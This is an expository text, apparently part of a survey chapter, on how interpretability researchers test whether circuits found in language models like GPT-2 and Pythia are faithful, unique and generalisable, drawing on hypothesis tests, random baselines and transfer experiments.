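Researchers can compare a circuit with other subgraphs of the same model even when the correct circuit isn't known. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but that score alone doesn't show whether 26 other heads would have kept as much.

Shi and colleagues approach this question with statistical hypothesis tests. Each test rejects its *null hypothesis* only if the observed result would have a probability below 5% if that hypothesis were true. They applied five tests to six circuits: the two compiled circuits for X-Proportion and list reversal, and the four circuits in trained models for induction, docstrings, indirect objects and greater-than.

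### Three strict tests

The strict tests compare a circuit with an ideal. Let $s$ be the task score on a prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit, and $\bar C$ its complement.

The *equivalence* test asks whether the circuit and the model beat each other equally often. If $\Delta = s(C(x),y) - s(M(x),y)$, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

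Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the circuit may outscore the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The size of the difference doesn't count, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest passes.

The *independence* test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still depend on the full model's scores:

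$$H_0:\ s(\bar C(X),Y) \perp\!\!\!\perp s(M(X),Y)$$

The symbol means "is statistically independent of". Shi and colleagues used a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, then shuffled the model's scores among the prompts many times. If the shuffled scores rarely produce as strong a relationship as the real ones, the complement still carries information about the task.

The *minimality* test looks for edges that do nothing. Wang and colleagues' minimality score measures how much a head matters in a favourable situation, but gives no standard for how much is enough. Shi and colleagues get their standard from edges that shouldn't matter. They add a random path from input to output, which gives an *inflated* circuit $C^I$, and then remove one of the new edges, $e^I$. Let $\delta(e,C)$ be the average absolute change in the task score from removing edge $e$ from circuit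 $C$. For each edge in the original circuit, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ P\big(\delta(e,C) > \delta(e^I,C^I)\big) > 0.9$$

The hypothesis tested for each edge is that removing it matters more than removing a random extra edge over 90% of the time. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, the circuit contains an unnecessary edge and fails. Because testing many edges would produce false alarms, Shi and colleagues divide the 5% threshold by the number of edges. Conmy and colleagues' version of the indirect object circuit has 1,041 edges, so the threshold for each is about 0.005%.

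A circuit passes each of these three tests if the null hypothesis is not rejected. Shi and colleagues state the opposite in the caption of their results table, but that conflicts with the hypotheses and their discussion of the results.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion (compiled) | None, always ties | Pass | Pass | Pass |
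| List reversal (compiled) | None, always ties | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's only pass, on the minimality test, is doubtful because an appendix to the same paper lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal. The appendix also reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

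The induction circuit had an advantage on minimality because it should have had few unnecessary edges. Conmy and colleagues had found it with ACDC, which removes edges that have little effect, and Shi and colleagues tested it with the same zero ablation used in the search.

Shi and colleagues also removed edges one by one, starting with the least important. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its edges, and the indirect object circuit about a fifth, without becoming less faithful. Some of these surplus edges probably come from how Conmy and colleagues translated the published circuits. Where the original diagram of the indirect object circuit connects two groups of heads, their version connects every head in one group to every head in the other.

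Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence on its own, because a circuit passes whenever the test fails to detect a problem. Suppose a circuit beats the model on only 30% of prompts, and a researcher tests it on 20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the equivalence test rejects the null hypothesis only if the circuit wins on at most 3 prompts or at least 17, so the flawed circuit passes about 89% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests wrongly pass a circuit.

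### Random circuits as a yardstick

The other two tests ask only whether a circuit is better than a random one. For *sufficiency*, let $F(M,C)$ be the average squared difference between the circuit's and the model's task scores, so that a lower value means a more faithful circuit. If $C^r$ is a random circuit, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M,C) < F(M,C^r)\big) < 0.9$$

This time a circuit passes if the test rejects the null hypothesis, which supports the claim that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by combining random walks from the model's input to its output until it has enough edges. Choosing individual edges at random would make the test easier to pass, since many of them wouldn't be on a complete path from input to output.

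They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. If a circuit were better than exactly 90% of all random circuits, the number $X$ that it beat out of 100 would follow a binomial distribution:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.9^{i}\, 0.1^{100-i}$$

The probability of beating 95 or more is 5.8%, and the probability of beating 96 or more is 2.4%, so a circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits to pass at the 5% level. Failing this test isn't strong evidence against a circuit, because one that is better than 95% of random circuits beats at least 96 of the 100 only about 44% of the time.

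The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the edges. So even the two circuits that failed every strict test are far from arbitrary subgraphs.

These percentages can't be used to rank the circuits, because a random circuit is less likely to contain a long list of edges by chance. If a random circuit had a 90% chance of keeping each edge independently, it would contain all 37 edges of the docstring circuit about 2% of the time. The probability that it would contain all 1,041 edges of the indirect object circuit is about $10^{-48}$. Shi and colleagues account for this by comparing a curve of how often random circuits match a circuit's faithfulness with a curve of how often they contain that circuit. If the circuit is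 the whole mechanism, random circuits should match its faithfulness only when they contain it. By this standard, the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit, although the two had looked similar in the sufficiency test.

The test of *partial necessity* compares the damage from removing circuits:

$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M,\bar C) > F(M,\bar{C^r})\big) \le 0.9$$

A circuit passes if, in over 90% of comparisons, removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits contained only edges outside the tested circuit. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and so could include some of its edges.

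Shi and colleagues found that, for the indirect object and greater-than tasks, replacing only the circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing the whole model's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same for the indirect object heads. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation, and they conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

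In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the sufficiency test to circuits found by their own search method, which calculates, without patching, how much each head contributes to later ones. Their indirect object circuit had only 0.4% of the model's nodes, where a node is a head at one position, but it was more faithful than 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the nodes.

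This threshold is lower than Shi and colleagues' 90%, and Hsu and colleagues repeated the random sampling only ten times. If that means ten random circuits at each size, even a circuit that beat all ten would not pass the test at the 5% level, because a circuit better than exactly 80% of random circuits would do so with a probability of $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$.

### Searching a network that cannot do the task

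Random circuits provide a baseline for a finished circuit. Conmy and colleagues devised a control for the search method, which is to run it on a network that can't do the task. If the method still finds a "circuit" for the task, that circuit is spurious, and the method may also find spurious circuits in networks that can do the task.

They used a small attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, and 40 passages of web text in which a pair of tokens "A B" occurs twice. They measured the KL divergence only where the model has to predict the second "B". For the control, they made a *reset network* by shuffling the weights in each layer's query, key and value matrices. This destroys the model's ability to do induction but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations. They then used each method to search for a subgraph of the reset network that reproduced the original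 model's predictions.

All three methods did much better on the trained network than on the reset one, so they were detecting something real. But with zero ablation, subnetwork probing and the older gradient ranking also made progress on the reset network. Subnetwork probing did so with corrupted activations too, though to a lesser extent. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

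The result for subnetwork probing is plausible, because a method that optimises many settings at once can more easily fit a target by chance. The control doesn't rule out other errors by ACDC, such as keeping only one of two interchangeable heads. It also covers only one task in one very small model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar argument about the whole field. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistical methods of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. According to the paper, several kinds of interpretability method, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

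### How much the sample of prompts matters

A search can also return different circuits from the same trained model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like an average from a survey. They measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

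Averaging over prompts reduces this noise but does not remove it. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of this size hardly matters for an edge with a large effect, but it can move an edge near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

To see how much circuits change, the researchers used *bootstrap resampling*. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, searched for a circuit again, and did this 100 times. They compared the resulting sets of edges, $E_1$ and $E_2$, with the *Jaccard index*:

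$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. The average was 0.561 over three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). Two circuits of 100 edges with this index share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 shared edges in circuits of that size. Changing the prompts can also matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another.

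The search settings sometimes affected which circuit was found more than the sample did. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges with an index of 0.086, so they shared about three edges. Yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts.

Instability doesn't prove that a model has several good circuits. Méloux and colleagues distinguish it from *non-identifiability*, where several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Their circuits from bootstrap samples also matched the full model poorly, disagreeing with it on 44% of prompts on average, so differences between those circuits are weak evidence that the model has more than one good circuit.

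### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every subgraph, which removes the noise of the search. In their earlier study of identifiability, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

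They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A network could compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which involve different intermediate steps. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, which gave a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

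As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates. Language models also have to fit many abilities into the same weights, so there is some hope that this limits their number of explanations too.

The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the network as a whole has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

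Many subgraphs can compute XOR correctly because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise in the experiment. A language task with thousands of prompts and a continuous score rules out many more subgraphs, so the numbers from these small networks don't carry over directly to language tasks.

### Several circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 on purpose. Their search learns which edges to keep by minimising a sum of penalties:

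$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The first three terms favour circuits that do the task, have few edges and have a complement that can't do the task. The last term penalises edges that an earlier circuit uses. During each test, the researchers set every edge outside the circuit to zero.

For the indirect object task, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. The paper describes this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. The method also found pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap for the docstring task and several tests of grammar.

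Other search methods gave varying results too. When the researchers changed the arbitrary order in which ACDC goes through the heads of a layer, its indirect object circuits averaged about 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit. With another method, Edge Pruning, circuits from different random starts had 35 edges in common when the search optimised the choice between the names and 226 when it matched the model's whole output distribution, perhaps because the stricter target rules out more alternatives.

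Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds roughly a fixed amount to the answer, different sets of edges can have nearly the same total. GPT-2 small has so many edges that the number of possible 1,000-edge circuits has more than 1,900 digits. The totals don't need to be identical, because a small difference doesn't change which name the model predicts if one name is clearly ahead.

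This argument also shows how little it takes for two circuits to count as equally good. Here they only have to choose the right name equally often, even if their logit differences and intermediate steps differ.

Some of the paper's results point to a common core. In 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit. If each circuit's roughly 930 edges were chosen at random, there would almost never be even one edge common to all 20. With only those 11 edges, the model favored the right name on over 90% of prompts. The two nearly separate circuits also aren't fully independent. Removing the second leaves over 90% of the first circuit's edges in place, but the remaining model does no better than guessing. Either the shared edges are essential, or the damaged remainder of the model interferes with the first circuit.

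The researchers found a circuit of only three edges within the 11. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value of head 10.7, and then to the output. On its own, this circuit favored the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which in the intact model attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. It probably succeeds here because the three-edge circuit gives its query and key no input. The head then cannot distinguish positions, so it should attend to them all equally. It would lower each name's logit once per occurrence, penalising "John" twice and "Mary" once. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, using a head that normally lowers the right answer's logit.

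The researchers argue that even these three edges are unnecessary. Without them, the search could not find an accurate circuit for the mixed task, but it could when all the sentences were ABBA or all were BABA. Those cases are much easier because a circuit could succeed using position alone.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a more direct check in pretrained language models from three families. The researchers took the group of neurons that a typical study would report as responsible for the answer to a natural-language question, and tested every subset of it. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the number of valid circuits depends partly on the ablation method.

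### One mechanism or a weaker claim

One reply is that different circuits can be versions of the same mechanism, as the title of Bayat Makou and colleagues' *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests. Suppose any two of the four S-Inhibition heads, together with any one of the three Name Movers, were enough to choose the right name. That would give $6 \times 3 = 18$ different lists of heads. The steps would be the same for every list, with the S-Inhibition heads signaling which name to avoid and the Name Mover copying the other one.

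Researchers can test whether two circuits work the same way by comparing what they compute. If both use the position of the repeated name, inserting a false position signal should change their answers in the same way. A low Jaccard index doesn't show that the circuits work differently, because it weights every edge equally and counts two interchangeable heads as completely different.

The XOR networks could be interpreted as following different logical steps, and the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 probably works differently from the one Wang and colleagues described. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can run several algorithms for the same task in parallel.

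Another reply is to make a weaker claim about circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues still consider circuits meaningful, but describe each as "one valid realisation among many". On this view, a faithful circuit is a sufficient subgraph, meaning a set of edges that can produce the behaviour under a particular ablation. Finding one does not establish whether the intact model relies on those edges.

Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation helps people predict or control the model. If it does matter, choosing the smallest circuit is a poor way to settle on one, because one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that also require a causal justification for leaving components out.

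Finding a sufficient circuit shows that a few components can perform a task. That isn't enough for someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because disabling one sufficient circuit may leave another intact.

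## Whether the results hold on other prompts and on natural text

A researcher who finds and tests a circuit on one set of templates has shown only that it works on those templates. The indirect object circuit's score of 87%, for example, doesn't measure what its 26 heads do when both names occur twice. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which this circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. Other researchers have measured how well such results hold on other inputs, from prompts with a few extra words to sentences from Wikipedia.

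### One more mention of the right name

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the published indirect object circuit on prompts that its stated algorithm can't solve. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occurred twice. A longer version added "Mary sat on a bench". Wang and colleagues had already shown that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes on similar sentences, but had not run the circuit on them.

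When a prompt repeats both names, an algorithm that discards repeated names has no name left to output. If the circuit instead discarded the most frequent name, it would wrongly choose John in the longer version. Nainani and colleagues measured the logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
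| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit no longer matched the full model. It gave the right name almost every time, while the full model's confidence fell with each extra mention.

The ablation explains most of the gap. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition are active only at the second "John". Nainani and colleagues followed the original test and replaced all other paths into these heads with averages, which removed the signal that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit could then detect only "John" as a repeat, so the S-Inhibition heads steered the Name Movers away from it. S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the intact model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. The same ablation causes no such problem on the original sentences because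 they have no second "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit that does match the model on the new prompts. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" added 10 edges to the original 110 and gave a faithfulness of 0.77. For prompts with three mentions, 20 extra edges gave 0.78. Neither circuit needed new heads.

The list of heads therefore held up better than the algorithm. When both names are repeated, the model still favours Mary at odds of about 8 to 1, so it must have some way to choose between two repeated names. Two S-Inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the intact model, which probably helps. The model also does better when the right name comes first, and one of the Previous Token heads mostly picks up whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues did not work out the full rule.

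Reusing the same heads is also fairly weak evidence for a shared mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the question-answering test ARC. Circuits made of single neurons are much more specific to their task.

### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

A circuit that researchers find by averaging over many prompts may not describe how the model handles any particular one. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts at the heads that directly affect the answer and looks for what made each one attend where it did. Before softmax, a head's attention score from position $d$ to position $s$ depends on the residual streams $x_d$ and $x_s$ at the two positions:

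$$x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s, \qquad \Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The matrix $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. The sum splits it into separate channels, each of which responds to one direction in each stream. A *signal* is what one earlier component writes into one channel. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the head's attention weight falls below a threshold. It records the removed signals as edges, then repeats the process for the components that wrote them. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

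Franco and colleagues used sentences with 15 different wordings and both name orders, ABBA and BABA, and traced circuits only where the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many small groups by wording instead of name order.

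The same head can appear in both groups but receive different signals. Name Mover 9.9 copies the right name in both orders, but the signals it receives at the last word in one order point partly opposite to those in the other (a negative cosine similarity). In the typical BABA circuit, where the right name comes second, four heads mark that name with a signal that the researchers automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". That signal would not help in ABBA sentences, where the right name comes first, and Name Mover 9.9 instead receives more general signals about parallel structure.

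The labels are tentative because language models wrote and judged them. By the researchers' own criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The multilingual model mGPT gave a similar result on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. They shared many components but often used different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though four languages provide only six pairs to compare.

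Franco and colleagues found that the traced signals differ between the two groups, but they did not run the circuits from one group on the other group's prompts. An ABBA circuit might therefore still work on BABA sentences.

### Different edges, same computation

"Many Circuits, One Mechanism" includes this kind of transfer test, with a milder change to the inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave Pythia models five words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, so that the target should come next. They varied only how common the words were in the Pile, Pythia's public training corpus. Four sets of prompts used words from different frequency bands, and a control set sampled words in proportion to their frequency. The researchers matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words.

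They ran the ACDC search on three independent samples from each of the five sets in five models, which gave 75 circuits. In every model, circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

To find out whether these differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared. They added the edges unique to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

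$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the same band}}$$

The extra edges do not seem to be specific to rare words, since they helped nearly as much with common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own frequency band and by 73.3 on the others, so their efficiency, the ratio of the second gain to the first, was 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

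Most of the band-specific edges seem to be noise from the search. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three samples from their band, and they could not do the task alone. In every model but the smallest, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared core lacked.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers in which the first token determines whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −6%. The circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits found in repeated searches on the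 same rule.

The looser test keeps every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, which can hide such differences. In Pythia-1.4B, it raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%, making them look like a nearly complete circuit.

Circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, generally without this gap.

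These results show that circuits with different edges can do the same computation, but they come from changing how common a word is, which leaves the structure of the prompt intact. Changing the name order alters that structure, so the groups in Franco and colleagues' study may not share one mechanism.

### From templates to Wikipedia

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, took a circuit found using template sentences and tested it on sentences written by people. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts a singular or plural verb after openings such as "The key to the cabinet". Their circuit has ten neurons that process whether the subject is singular or plural, one attention head that carries this information to the last word, and eight neurons there that affect which verb form the model predicts.

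Their metric is the *agreement gap* $G$, the log probability of the verb that fits the original sentence minus that of the verb that fits a copy with the other number ("The keys to the cabinet"). Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when they mean-ablate the circuit. For sufficiency, they run the original sentence with the circuit's activations from the copy and measure how far the gap moves towards the copy's:

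$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{copy}}}$$

On the original template, the swap moved the gap from 3.48 to −2.30. The copy's gap was −3.48, so sufficiency was $5.78/6.96 \approx 83\%$.

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause before the verb | 86% | 89% |
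| Object relative clause before the verb | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| 80 examples from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with new words. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verbs. It stayed between 81% and 88% when the researchers added adjectives, opening phrases or a longer phrase before the verb.

It fell to 42% when Yao and colleagues put an adverb just before the verb. The swap then moved the gap only from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still preferred the original verb. They suggest that the eight neurons at the end may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase.

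The Wikipedia result is encouraging but covers a narrow range of text. The researchers had to write a counterpart to each example by hand, as in the pair "The cost of construction is" and "The costs of construction are", and many of the examples have nearly the same form as the template. Yao and colleagues also recalculated the averages for mean ablation on each new set of sentences, so they reused the list of components but not the replacement values. In both tests the rest of the model kept running, which is less demanding than running the circuit alone.

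### Induction heads on ordinary text

An induction head that copies random tokens can also copy ordinary prose. Olsson and colleagues ran one on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, with its opening sentences repeated at the end. The head helped predict repeated names such as "Dursley", the phrase "a small son" and the repeated sentences by attending to their earlier occurrences.

However, a researcher who used only natural text could easily overlook induction heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far each head's output departs from its average behaviour in a given context. On natural text, induction heads ranked in the bottom third on this measure, because the repetition they respond to is rare there. On repeated text, the measure increased more for four of them than for any other heads in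 the model.

Artificial sequences can also be so hard for a model that the test reveals little. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, placed two random tokens, A and B, in a sequence of 256 tokens and repeated only A at the end. The intact models rarely predicted B. Baseline accuracy was 4.05% for Pythia-1B, 1.00% for OLMo-1B and 4.80% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE, so removing a few heads could lower it only slightly. Xu also checked the results on web text, at positions where the next token had appeared earlier. This filter finds many real opportunities to copy, but it also includes common words such as "the", which a model can often predict without copying.

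When a model copies meaningful text, it may use a mechanism that random tokens don't test. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of whole words and matter for translation. The two kinds work in parallel on meaningful text. A test with random tokens can find the token-copying heads but misses the concept induction heads, because it contains no meaningful text for them to copy.

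*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports a similar difference in text that models generate. Models can repeat themselves after natural text and after prompts with examples to follow. The output looks the same in both cases, but the token probabilities and attention head activity differ, which suggests at least partly separate mechanisms. The two kinds of repetition may become more alike as they continue.

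### The same sum as symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. Performance depended on the format. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems.

For each format, the researchers used only problems the model had solved to find the MLP neurons in the later layers that most affected the answer. They kept the neurons common to all three lists. In Llama-3-8B, keeping about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer and mean-ablating the other neurons in those layers left performance on addition and subtraction close to the full model's. Removing the shared neurons reduced performance far more than removing random ones.

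They next took problems the model had solved when they were written in code or words but failed when they were written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. For division, copying from code to symbols was less reliable and got worse when they copied more neurons.

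Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model mostly uses one arithmetic circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They copied activations from layers where the answer forms, so they may have copied the answer itself into the failed run. If so, the result shows that the late neurons represent answers similarly in every format, but not why the failed run went wrong.

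Their tests also left attention and the earlier layers intact, and those parts have to extract the numbers from very different kinds of text. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues, which found a small set of attention connections for direct arithmetic that failed on word problems and code. The last steps of a circuit can therefore work on other kinds of text even when the whole circuit does not.

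### Which models researchers have tested

By late 2026, these studies covered only fairly small models.

| What changed in the inputs | Models |
|---|---|
| Extra mentions of the right name | GPT-2 small |
| Name order and wording | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2 2B |
| Language | mGPT, Gemma-2 2B |
| How common the words are | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters |
| New sentence structures and Wikipedia text | Pythia-1B |
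| Symbols, word problems and code | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B |

There is especially little evidence that whole circuits found with templates also hold on text written by people. In the table, the only such evidence comes from one grammatical task in one model.

### Does a circuit have to work elsewhere?

On one view, a circuit is specific to a particular set of inputs and doesn't have to hold on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues include the dataset in the definition of a behaviour, and Miller and colleagues also include the choice of ablation. On this view, a sentence with two repeated names is a different task, so the indirect object circuit's poor score on such sentences doesn't refute the circuit.

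This standard is reasonable for a claim about which components matter on certain prompts, but too lenient for a claim about an algorithm. "Discard any name that occurs twice" implies a prediction for every sentence with a repeated name, not just those built from the fifteen templates. Nainani and colleagues showed that the prediction is wrong for some of these sentences. People who want to use a circuit to predict or change a model's behaviour also need it to work on text that wasn't generated from a template.

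Others would say that researchers have not understood a mechanism if it changes with the wording of the prompt. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) partly supports this view. It defines circuit stability as how consistent a model's circuit is across inputs, and reports that this stability can predict whether the model will generalise to longer or differently structured problems. So a changing circuit may indicate a weakness in the model as well as in the explanation.

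But the transfer tests on Pythia show that changes in a circuit's edges are not enough to establish that the mechanism has changed. A model may also really use different methods for different prompts. If GPT-2 small identifies the right name by different signals in ABBA and BABA sentences, a researcher who knows which signals it uses in each understands more than one who has a single average circuit for both. A change that the explanation did not predict, such as the agreement circuit's failure after an adverb, is a more serious problem. To find such limits, researchers have to state which inputs their explanation covers and then test it on inputs just outside the original templates.
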